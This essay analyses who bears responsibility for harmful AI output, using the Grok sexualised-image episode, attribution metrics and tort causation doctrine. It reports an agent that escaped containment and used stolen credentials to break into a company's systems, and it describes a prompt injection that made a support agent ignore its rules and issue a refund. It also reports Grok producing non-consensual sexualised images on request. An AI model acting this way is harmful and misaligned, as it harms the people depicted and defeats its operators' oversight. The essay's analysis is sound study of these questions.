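# Who Is Responsible for Harmful AI Output: the User's Prompt or the Model?

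## What is being divided between the user and the model?

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, sound and video in response to a prompt, which is the instruction a user types. Some of this output, such as a fake nude picture of a real woman or a false report that a named man committed a crime, harms people. A court or regulator then has to decide who is responsible: the user, the company that built the system, or the company that offered it to the public, which may be the same one. Much of the argument is about which parts of the output came from the user and which came from the system. *User-instructed content* is what the prompt specified, and *model-originated content* is what the prompt left open and the system supplied. Lawyers disagree about whether legal responsibility can be divided the same way.

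### The Grok dispute

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users can tag Grok's account beneath someone's post and ask it to change the picture, and Grok posts the altered picture as a public reply. Premium subscribers had already had this feature for a year, and xAI opened image generation to all X users that December, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* by the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). X limited the feature to paying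 users on 8 January. A week later, it said that no one could ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing anymore, but Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual content.

The most quoted figure for the episode, three million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made in eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled pictures, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. The sampling error is less than one percentage point. The doubts are about how the pictures were classified, because an AI tool did the sorting, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports, and the definition included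 any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures in the sample, and chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

The Center also worked without the prompts or the original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the analysts therefore could not tell whether Grok had edited a photograph or made a picture from words alone, whether the original was already revealing, or whether the person had agreed. So the figure measures how much sexualised material the system produced, but not who specified what. Conger and colleagues looked only at images of women and used a different method, running two AI models over 525,000 of the pictures and checking a selection by hand. They estimated that there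 were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which makes the order of magnitude hard to doubt.

For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the European nonprofit AI Forensics, looked at what users typed, collecting 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, along with 20,000 images. About 95% of the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the post they were replying to. At least about a quarter of the mentions asked for a picture, while others asked questions or wanted something else. Requests to put a woman into skimpier clothing were common, and 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), adds that plain requests were enough and users did not have to trick the system.

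### The pen argument

On 3 January an X account named DogeDesigner defended Grok by comparing it to a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does" (IANS, *Elon Musk Warns Users Of Grok AI Against Creating Illegal Content*, 2026). Musk replied, without repeating the comparison, that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's Safety account then repeated his warning and extended it to anyone "using or prompting" Grok (Salvaggio, *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*, 2026).

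The company has held to this position. Under its terms of service, users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces, according to AI Forensics. In July 2026 the company sued a user for the first time, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, said that people who try to make such material should face prosecution. Rankin (2026) reports that statement in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, along with the states' opposing claim that the company removed safeguards other developers use because weak ones helped it sell the product.

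Set out in steps, the pen argument runs like this:

1. Whoever decides what an instrument produces is responsible for what it produces.
2. The person who prompts Grok decides what it produces, just as the person holding a pen decides what it writes.
3. A company that merely makes or supplies the instrument decides nothing about the particular product.
4. So the user is responsible for a harmful picture, and the company is not.

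Hardly anyone disputes the first half of the conclusion, that the user is responsible. A man who orders a fake nude of his colleague has done wrong whatever one thinks of xAI. The second half, that xAI is not responsible, depends on step 3 and on an assumption the post leaves out, that only one party can be responsible for a picture. Read literally, Musk's reply covers only the user and leaves the company's position open. The comparison with uploading also obscures the model's part, because an uploader supplies a finished picture for X to store, while a prompter supplies a sentence and usually a photograph of someone clothed, from which the model makes the nude.

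The obvious reply is that a pen supplies no content. If a user asks for a woman in a bikini, the photograph shows her face and perhaps her posture, but the model has to supply the skin and the shape of the body under her clothes. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the lawyer Sophia Rios filed in a federal court in California for a woman in a Grok picture, a reporter asked Grok for images of the singer Taylor Swift in August 2025, did not ask for nudity, and got topless videos. The complaint attributes this to a setting that xAI marketed as "spicy" mode, so a defender could argue that choosing the setting is itself an instruction. Even so, DogeDesigner's post went on to say that what you get depends "a lot" on what you put in, which leaves some room for the model's contribution.

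Unlike a pen, an AI model can also refuse. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test that nine Reuters reporters ran between 14 and 28 January. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced the pictures in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said outright that the pictures would be used to degrade someone. In a second round, Grok produced them in 29 of 43 attempts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts every time. The test was small, and the reporters did not ask for full nudity, so some of the pictures may have been lawful. But because the prompts were so similar, the user doesn't explain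 why Grok made the pictures and the other systems refused.

AI Forensics found a similar effect over time. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% by mid-January. The paywall had changed who was requesting images by then, which makes the comparison less reliable. The drop is still consistent with the group's view that X had added some safeguards, meaning training, filters and refusals intended to stop harmful output.

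A defender of the pen analogy can answer that many colour photocopiers will not copy a banknote, but a manufacturer is not a forger just because its machine lacks that feature. It seems right that the ability to refuse does not by itself create a duty to refuse, and that supplying some of the content is not the same as being to blame for it. The objection still defeats the analogy, because it shows that steps 2 and 3 are false of Grok as they stand. But what the company owes the woman in the photograph is a separate question that depends on what the company controlled.

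### How an output comes about

The developer first trains the model by running an enormous collection of text or images through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until it can reproduce the patterns in the collection. A model that can draw naked bodies has usually learned to do so from pictures of them. The *Class Action Complaint* notes that OpenAI and Google filter sexual and abusive material out of the training data for their image and video generators, and alleges that xAI did not filter to that standard.

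The next part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request and that the user usually doesn't see. The deployer, the company that offers the model to the public in a service, writes it. xAI publishes its system prompts, and the complaint quotes one that places "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions add some. A separate safety prompt prohibits child sexual abuse material but, according to the complaint, not fake images of women. Rankin reports that Virginia's attorney general alleges xAI also instructed the model to "assume good intent".

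The user then adds a prompt, sometimes with a photograph, and the model processes the two sets of instructions together. It generates an answer rather than looking up a stored one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one more or less at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the prompt steering each step. This is called sampling, and it explains why the same prompt can give different results. Suppose that a model asked about a certain man has a 2% probability of starting a false sentence about a conviction. Then about one in fifty people who type that question will read that he is a criminal, even though they all typed the same thing.

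In symbols, the system draws an output *y* from a probability distribution P(*y* | *s*, *x*; *θ*), where *x* is the user's prompt, *s* the system prompt and *θ* the trained parameters. The user chooses only *x*. The developer set *θ* months earlier, the deployer wrote *s*, and the draw itself is chance. (Chance does not always let the user off, since someone who presses the button twenty times and keeps the worst picture has made a choice too.)

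A prompt filter checks the request and can block it before the model produces anything. An output classifier is a second model that checks whether a finished picture is acceptable before the user sees it. The complaint alleges that xAI did not properly implement prompt filtering in the version of Grok on X.

The developer and the deployer are often one company, and with Grok they were under common ownership. They can also be unrelated, as when a shop rents a model from a laboratory and adds its own instructions. The fourth party is the victim, who controls none of these stages and may never have used the service. Terms of service can settle matters between a company and its users, but not with a victim who never accepted them. The California case now has four plaintiffs, and xAI has argued that three of them accepted X's terms, which require lawsuits to be filed in Texas. The fourth plaintiff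 is not alleged to be an X user. According to KQED, she says that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

### Four cases

Grok's pictures show one pattern, which is unusually simple because the user wanted the harm and asked for it. Three other patterns complicate the question of responsibility in different ways, so all four need names.

*The requested image* is the Grok pattern: a user orders a sexualised picture of a real person, and the system makes it.

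In *the embellished advertisement*, a fraudster asks a model to write an advertisement for an investment. The model adds false claims that he didn't supply, such as a guaranteed return or a nonexistent licence, and people lose their savings. He intended to cheat them, but the model made up the claims that deceived them.

In *the invented accusation*, the user does nothing wrong. They ask a neutral question about a real person, and the model accuses that person of a crime that never happened.

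In *the crime after advice*, a user acts on what a chatbot said and injures someone. The harm is separate from the output, and the user's decision to act comes between them.

### Some legal vocabulary

X's warning to users was mostly about crime, which the state prosecutes and punishes. Disputes over AI companies are more often civil. In a civil claim, a person who says they were wronged asks a court for money or an order to stop. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, says people in Grok's pictures may be able to sue for invasion of privacy or defamation (publishing a damaging falsehood), among other things. They may be able to sue users who make or share the images and, "in limited cases", developers. Governments can also bring civil cases. Virginia is suing under its consumer protection statute and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation.

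A claim has elements, the facts that the plaintiff must establish, such as that the defendant did something wrongful and that it caused the harm. In the United States, a defendant can challenge a claim early with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would give a remedy on those facts. The ruling doesn't settle whether the allegations are true, and a company that loses the motion can still win the case. Many of the rulings on AI so far are of this kind, so they show more about what the law might allow than about what anybody did. Some rulings decide only where and when a case will go forward. For example, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused in September 2026 to pause the Grok class action, a suit by a few people on behalf of many, or to move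 it to Texas.

The last distinction is between having no liability and having a defence. A company has no liability if an element of the claim is missing, for example because it did not cause the harm. It has a defence if a rule protects it even when every element is present. The plaintiff usually has to prove the elements, and the defendant the defence. India's IT ministry was threatening to take away a defence when it warned X in January that the company could lose its safe harbour, a conditional exemption from liability. Even without that defence, X would owe nothing to a woman shown in a Grok picture until she had proved her claim.

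## How much of an output comes from the prompt?

If responsibility depended on whether content was instructed by the user or originated with the model, someone would have to measure how much of an output came from each. Computer scientists have proposed measuring this in text by how predictable the prompt makes the output. Another method is to change the prompt or the model, run the system again and see whether the harm still occurs. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same output.

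### Measuring surprise

Since a language model picks its words by probability, one can calculate how likely it was to write a whole passage. In information theory, the negative logarithm of that probability is the passage's *surprisal*, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a prompt greatly lowers a passage's surprisal, the prompt presumably supplied much of what is in it.

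Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned this idea into a score. Write I(*y*) for the surprise of an output *y* without the prompt, and I(*y* | *x*) for its surprise given the prompt *x*. The human contribution is then

φ = (I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)) / I(*y*)

Suppose a short paragraph carries 120 bits without the prompt and 30 bits with it. The prompt accounts for 90 of the 120 bits, or 75%. If the paragraph instead carries 95 bits with the prompt, the prompt accounts for only 25, or about 21%.

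To test the score, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 texts of each of four kinds (news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts) and had models write new versions from less and less material: a full draft to polish, a summary, a title and, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The score fell in that order for every kind of text. The researchers also showed three people 1,500 pairs of prompts with their outputs and asked which of each pair had more human contribution. The majority agreed with the score 95.93% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions defined human contribution as the share of information that came from the human, so the annotators were in effect estimating the score by eye. The researchers also used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which made the answer fairly clear.

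Asking for a longer text from the same title lowered the score, as expected of a ratio. But by this measure, a user who asks for a false story about a neighbour would reduce his own share by requesting eight hundred words instead of two hundred. Xie and colleagues do not offer the score as a judgement about authorship, and they apply it only to text, not to pictures like Grok's.

The score can also change when nobody's contribution has. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) started with prompts that consisted of a headline and added eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11", for the model to copy into its news article. The model is almost certain to produce such a string when the prompt contains it but would almost never do so otherwise, so the score counts the string as almost entirely human contribution. For one model, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75.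 On the thirty articles they compared, a headline with the identifiers scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas.

This happens because the score is a weighted average over the parts of a text, and each part's weight is its share of the total surprise. If the body of an article has 400 units of surprise and scores 0.40, and a string of copied codes has 100 units and scores 0.95, the whole article scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. The meaning of the parts does not affect the calculation.

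Harm usually depends on meaning, so this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to assign blame with the score. Suppose a user pastes in accurate notes on a trial that ended in an acquittal and asks for a summary, and the model writes "convicted". If the summary has the figures from above, 120 bits without the notes and 30 with them, the prompt accounts for 75% of it. That is a fair description of the whole paragraph, but the prompt accounts for none of what makes it defamatory. One could calculate a score for the word alone. If "convicted" carries 2 bits without the notes and 5 with them, because the notes contradict it, its score is (2 − 5) / 2 = −1.5, and the blame clearly lies with the model. Amin and colleagues recommend publishing this kind of breakdown. But someone first has to decide that "convicted" is the word that matters, and they point out that this can't be determined from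 likelihoods.

The measure instead understates the user's contribution when a short prompt supplies everything harmful in the output. Suppose a user asks for a false news item saying that a named teacher has been arrested for theft, and the model adds a police station, a shocked headmaster and padding. If the item takes 120 bits to encode without the prompt and 95 with it, the user's share is 21%, although the user supplied the whole accusation.

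### Taking the instruction out

The alternative is a counterfactual test with two steps. The first removes the harmful instruction, runs the model many times and counts how often the harm still occurs. The second restores the instruction and gives the prompt to a better-guarded model. The test gives the right answer for both the trial summary and the arrested teacher. The request for a summary contains no harmful instruction to remove, and without the false claim of an arrest in the prompt, the model would hardly ever accuse the teacher.

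A model's output is partly random, so rerunning it with a different prompt may not show what that prompt would have produced on the original occasion. Some researchers therefore hold the random draw fixed while they change the prompt, which requires access to how the model samples its words. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that this is unnecessary. If the sampling is treated as truly random, what the model wrote after the actual prompt gives no information about what it would have written after a different one. Running the model again on the new prompt then gives a valid counterfactual, and anyone who can use the model can do it. The result is a probability, though, and rare harms take many runs to find. If a model makes a false accusation 2% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that fifty runs will contain none.

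"Remove the instruction" is also vague, since it could mean deleting a phrase, reversing it or replacing it with something neutral. Models react to almost any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical questions to the model DeepSeek-R1. It changed its answer to 14.9% of them when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. Likewise, a lawyer who deletes a phrase from a prompt and sees a libel disappear has not shown much about that phrase until she has also tried some harmless rewordings. This check matters less when the effect is large, as it often is with sexualised pictures.

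The harder problem comes when both the prompt and the model make a difference. Suppose that testers ran all four combinations and found these probabilities of harm:

| | Guarded model | Unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0 | 0.01 |
| Harmful prompt | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The numbers are invented, but the bottom row resembles the Reuters tests, in which Grok usually complied and its rivals refused. (Real comparisons are messier. Grok complied less often in the second round, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The drop was small enough to be chance. The rivals also differ from Grok in more than their safeguards.)

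How much of the 0.60 is due to the prompt depends on whether we change the prompt or the model first. If we start from a neutral prompt and a guarded model and change the prompt first, the prompt adds 0.02. If we change the model first, the prompt adds 0.59, taking the risk from 0.01 to 0.60. The *Shapley value* divides the 0.60 by averaging over both orders, so the prompt gets (0.02 + 0.59) / 2 = 0.305 and the model gets (0.01 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.295. The user would therefore seem to be responsible for slightly more than half.

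The prompt alone produces a risk of 0.02 and the unguarded model alone produces 0.01. The remaining 0.57, or 95% of the total risk, arises only when the two are combined. The Shapley value splits this joint part equally because it treats the parties symmetrically. That is a reasonable convention if we have no grounds to tell them apart, but the user and the company disagree about whether such grounds exist.

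Other conventions are just as easy to defend. A company with millions of users knows that some of them will type harmful prompts. If we take those prompts as given, the missing safeguards raise the risk from 0.02 to 0.60 and account for 97% of it. If we take the unguarded model as given, since the user found it that way, his prompt accounts for 98%. The Shapley split also depends on how many parties we count. If the developer and the deployer are separate companies, and either could have prevented the joint part of the risk with its own safeguards, that 0.57 splits three ways. The user's portion then falls from 0.285 to 0.19 for the same prompt.

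The starting point for comparison is also a choice. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) presents a formal model that defines an action's blameworthiness relative to an alternative action. For a user, the alternative might be a neutral prompt or no prompt at all. Compared with no prompt, the user is a cause of every output, including libel generated in response to an innocent question about a stranger. Courts begin with but-for causation, then apply their own rules about which causes count.

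### Pictures, conversations and agents

Real prompts are often harder to break into parts than these. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X announced its restrictions. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations with images. About 60% of the confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothing, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 20% for a new pose or angle. The study counted only explicit requests, so it doesn't show how often Grok sexualised someone unasked.

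The counterfactual test is easy to apply to a request like "put her in a bunny suit", because without those words the picture would rarely be sexual. But three quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of edit. If a user asks for an open shirt, wet fabric and a different pose, removing any one of these may still leave a sexualised picture, so the test could show that none of the three made a difference. The tester has to remove them together, and so must decide beforehand which instructions contributed to the harm. The text may also look harmless by itself. In 28% of the conversations the user asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching a picture of it, and the harm came from the words and the two images together.

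In a long conversation, the model partly shapes the user's instructions. Suppose a chatbot offers to make a story about a classmate more explicit and the user types "yes". The harm would not have happened without the "yes", so the counterfactual test counts it as decisive, even though the idea came from the model. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) deals with this by measuring surprise turn by turn, including how far each turn helps to predict the other party's next one. This describes a conversation better, but it gives a sequence of influences in both directions rather than a single share for the user.

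The transcript also doesn't show where the user got his words. Amin and colleagues compare a person who worked out a prompt himself with one who pasted in a prompt written by another AI. The two transcripts are identical. If the first person contributed 60% and the second nothing, any estimate based on the transcript must be off by at least 30 percentage points for one of them. This may not matter much for responsibility, since a man who pastes in an AI-written request for a fake nude of his colleague has still asked for it, even though he wrote none of the request.

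System prompts raise the question of whose instructions count as "the prompt". Amin and colleagues scored the same articles twice, once with the full prompt, including the identifiers, and once with only the visible part of the request. For one model, the average score was 85% human with the full prompt and 15% with only the visible part. A deployer's hidden instructions could raise the human share in the same way, because the score counts everything in the prompt as human input.

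The counterfactual test works better if the system prompt can be varied separately. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and Musk said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI then experimented with its own instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. One of their effects was that Grok followed users' hateful posts instead of refusing, so the replies resulted from both the users' prompts, which Musk blamed, and xAI's instructions, which users had not written. Only xAI could run the experiment that showed this.

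AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and choose the steps themselves, leave even more to the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden order to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund step only carried out the decision made just before it, though it may look like the step at fault. When researchers had AI models read transcripts of such failures and name the step at fault, the models were right about 14% of the time at best. The paper's remedy is again to intervene, by changing one step and checking whether the outcome changes.

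Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, think that attempts to separate the user's contribution from an agent's will often fail. The user responds to what the agent has done and the agent adapts to the user, until nobody can tell who contributed what. They call this "unmappability" and suggest that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent. Their argument is strongest for authorship, which may require sorting every element of a work, but for harm it is usually enough to ask which decisions would have prevented it.

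*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an incident in which the operator of a cybersecurity agent switched off its safety classifiers to measure its raw ability and gave it the goal of scoring well on a test. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company's systems, in a campaign that lasted four and a half days. No instruction specified the break-in, so it was model-originated content if anything is, but two human decisions, the goal and the disabled safeguards, explain a great deal of it.

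### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, who teaches communication at the University of California, Davis, builds a general account on cases like this. He describes an AI output as a composite of human intentions, laid down at five stages:

- Layer 0 is the objective, the goal that people chose for the system to optimise in training.
- Layer 1 is training, in which the developer selects the data and shapes the model's behaviour.
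- Layer 2 is deployment, where a company chooses the audience, the system prompt and the safeguards.
- Layer 3 is the user's prompt.
- Layer 4 is oversight once the system is in use, including the duty to respond when it causes harm.

On this account, nothing in an output is purely the machine's own, because every stage traces back to somebody's decision. The developer chose the process that made a particular sentence more or less likely, even though it did not choose the sentence. Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a one-faced die knows what it will show, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the odds. A language model is a die with a vast number of sides. Randomness does not excuse its developer, which is responsible for the odds to the extent that it knew or should have known about the dangerous ones. To show that companies control the odds, Hilbert cites a child-safety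 benchmark on which successive OpenAI models scored 8%, 90% and 77% for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation. He has given expert evidence in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not neutral, but that comparison does not depend on his neutrality.

The account refutes the pen argument's claim that the supplier decides nothing about the product. It still holds the user responsible, because responsibility rises with how specific a person's intention was, and a man who asks for a nude of his colleague has a very specific intention.

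Tracing decisions shows who took part in an output, but it doesn't determine their shares of responsibility, because somebody took part at every layer of every output, including harmless ones. Hilbert proposes to apportion responsibility by how much each party's intention shaped the harmful result, but that quantity had no unique value in the table above. He partly concedes this, writing that the layers aren't independent, because each shapes the later ones, and that the law divides shares "by a rule" rather than treating them as precise probabilities. His conclusion is less careful, since it presents the same legal questions as a way to measure each contributor's share.

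*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly divides responsibility between user and model without giving proportions. If a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and the model invents references to do so, both have contributed to the deception, and the paper holds that they share responsibility, but not equally.

Hilbert's example of a rule is American compensation for radiation exposure. Nobody can tell whether a particular worker's cancer came from the workplace, so the programme pays once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused it, and gives the worker the benefit of the remaining doubt. More precise measurement would change who qualifies, but favouring the worker was a choice about who should bear the uncertainty.

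## Does a harmful request break the chain from the developer to the harm?

Courts can decide who is liable without measuring each party's contribution precisely. In a negligence claim, they ask whether the defendant's carelessness caused the harm and whether a later event should end the defendant's responsibility for it. A developer that blames the user is often arguing that the user's request was such an event and broke the chain of causation.

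### The stolen taxi

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a plaintiff must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and injury. Causation has two parts, and the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019) illustrates both. In December 2009, a taxi driver parked at a housing complex in a high-crime part of Norwalk and went inside, leaving the taxi unlocked with the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana came to steal whatever was in the taxi, saw the key and took the taxi instead. The one driving nodded off and hit the car in front. He then tried to escape over the sidewalk and hit Brenda Snell, whose medical treatment cost millions of dollars. She sued the taxi driver and the taxi company but not the teenagers.

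The taxi driver's carelessness was a but-for cause of Snell's injuries, because the teenagers could not have driven off without the key. But-for causes extend back indefinitely, even to the invention of the car, so the law also requires proximate cause. The Connecticut court asks whether the harm was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk that the negligence created. Leaving a key in a taxi is careless because someone may steal the taxi and drive dangerously, which is how Snell was hurt.

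The theft and the reckless driving were intervening acts, since they came after the driver's mistake and before the injury. An intervening act is called a superseding cause only if it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. The jury found that the driver's negligence was a proximate cause of Snell's injuries, but also that the accident was outside the risk he had created, so she lost. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that these findings contradicted each other and ordered a new trial. The court said that a stranger's reckless or intentional crime can be a superseding cause, but not when the victim suffers the type of harm that the defendant's negligence risked.

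### Free acts and foreseeable crimes

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when we ask who caused a harm, we normally do not trace it back further than a person who brought it about freely and deliberately, knowing what he was doing. If one man leaves a can of petrol in a shed and another uses it to burn down a house, we say that the second man burned it down and the first only gave him the opportunity. An act isn't free in this sense if the person acted under a threat or by mistake, or was too young to understand.

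The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this idea strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The court quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an informed adult who chose to inject himself. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying the drug.

A developer could compare itself to Kennedy, since it supplies the means and an informed adult decides to use them. But Bosque harmed himself, whereas the woman in a Grok picture made no choice. Kennedy also faced a homicide charge, and civil courts are readier to hold someone responsible for what a third party did. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court made a decorator pay for jewellery that a thief took after he had left a client's house unlocked. Hart and Honoré accepted such decisions, because a person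 whose duty is to guard against other people's wrongdoing can't use that wrongdoing as an excuse.

American courts often consult the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the law that courts have made. A Restatement doesn't bind a court until the court adopts it. In the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), section 440 defines a superseding cause, and sections 442 to 449 set out when an intervening act counts as one:

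- Section 442 lists what to consider, including whether the harm differs in kind from the one the negligence threatened, whether the intervention looks extraordinary in hindsight, and how culpable the third person was.
- Under section 442A, an intervention does not supersede if the negligence created a foreseeable risk of harm through that very intervention.
- Section 442B covers a defendant whose negligence increased the risk of a particular harm. An intervention relieves that defendant only if a third person caused the harm intentionally and it was outside the scope of the risk.
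- Sections 443 to 447 deal with milder interventions, such as panicked reactions, attempts to protect someone and ordinary carelessness.
- Under section 448, a crime that exploits an opportunity the defendant carelessly created is a superseding cause, unless the defendant should have realised that someone might exploit it.
- Under section 449, if the likelihood of a third person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not prevent liability, even if it is a crime.

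According to H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a chapter of an online casebook, the Restatement (Third) reaches much the same results without the word "superseding". The Restatement also replaces "proximate cause" with "scope of liability", partly because the careless act is often not the cause nearest to the injury, as H2O explains. Section 29 limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or another person's independent act also caused the harm. Under Section 19, conduct can also be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else.

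Under these sections, a third party's crime does not relieve a defendant whose conduct was wrongful because it risked that crime. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives an example that shows how this reasoning differs from Hart and Honoré's. A badly made car stalls on a railway crossing, and a train driver in a vicious mood, who has plenty of time to stop, runs it down on purpose. Under section 34 the carmaker escapes liability because nobody could have expected this, just as it would if a sinkhole had swallowed the car. Hart and Honoré would instead focus on the fact that the driver acted deliberately. People who ask an AI system for fake nudes act both deliberately and predictably, so the two approaches point to opposite answers about the company's liability unless it had a duty to guard against such requests.

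Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement (Third) misstates the law on people who set the stage for another person's wrong, because it presents a recommendation to courts as a description of what courts do. Courts usually hold that nobody has a duty to prevent a third person from harming another, with limited exceptions. In 1999, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer by the owner of buildings that terrorists had bombed. Read literally, the three Restatement sections could make the manufacturer liable to every victim if it knew about the danger and failed to take reasonable steps against it.

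This is a good objection, and it shows that the rule about crimes can't settle a case by itself. The rule applies only once someone has established that the defendant wronged the victim by risking the crime. But an image generator is not much like fertiliser. A terrorist has to turn fertiliser into a bomb himself, far from the factory, while Grok makes the finished picture on its operator's computers. Goldberg and Zipursky also suggest that the law of negligence is basically about doing something to another person, rather than just creating a risk. A woman in a Grok picture can argue that xAI's own system did something to her. xAI would answer that the user did it, using Grok.

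### Where the prompt comes in

An intervening act has to come after the defendant's conduct and before the harm. A prompt comes after the developer has trained and released the model but before the model produces its output, so it can intervene between the release and the output but not between the output and the harm. If a user then shares a picture or acts on a chatbot's advice, that is a separate act that lawyers have to assess on its own.

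When Grok posted an altered picture as a public reply, most of the harm happened as soon as the output appeared. The request was the user's only act that could have broken the chain. If he made the picture in Grok's private app and sent it to the woman's colleagues a week later, the sending would be another intervening act. The company could then argue that it is responsible at most for making the picture, not for its publication. Under section 449, the answer would depend on whether the likelihood of sharing was part of what made the company careless. It probably was, since making a fake nude is dangerous largely because others may see it.

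The timing also depends on what the company did wrong. If the complaint is that the developer released the model without filtering its training data, the prompt came after the wrongful conduct and might be an intervening cause. But if the complaint is that the company ran no classifier on finished pictures, the failure happened after the prompt arrived, so the prompt can't be an intervening cause. The user's request is still a cause of the picture and may still affect who pays how much.

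A harmful prompt is a much better candidate for an intervening act when the model runs on the user's computer than when a company hosts it. A developer that publishes a model's parameters may have no further contact with it, and everything the user does comes after publication. A company that runs the model on its own computers takes part in every output, and it can watch what people ask for and change the system from one day to the next.

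### A plain request and a persistent one

The user's instruction is a but-for cause of the requested image, and the company's missing safeguards probably are too. Offering an image generator is not careless in itself, so the test is whether reasonable safeguards would have prevented the image. The rival systems' refusals in the Reuters tests suggest that such safeguards would have worked. A company could reply that the user would have gone to a disreputable "nudify" app instead, but courts don't usually excuse one wrongdoer because another would have done the same thing.

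Proximate cause is also fairly easy to establish against the company if the user simply asked for the content and got it. An image generator needs safeguards because people make such requests, so the likelihood of those requests is the kind of hazard section 449 describes. Five days before X limited the feature, Musk warned users against making illegal content. That warning helps the company on whether the user knew better, but hurts it on whether it could foresee what users would do.

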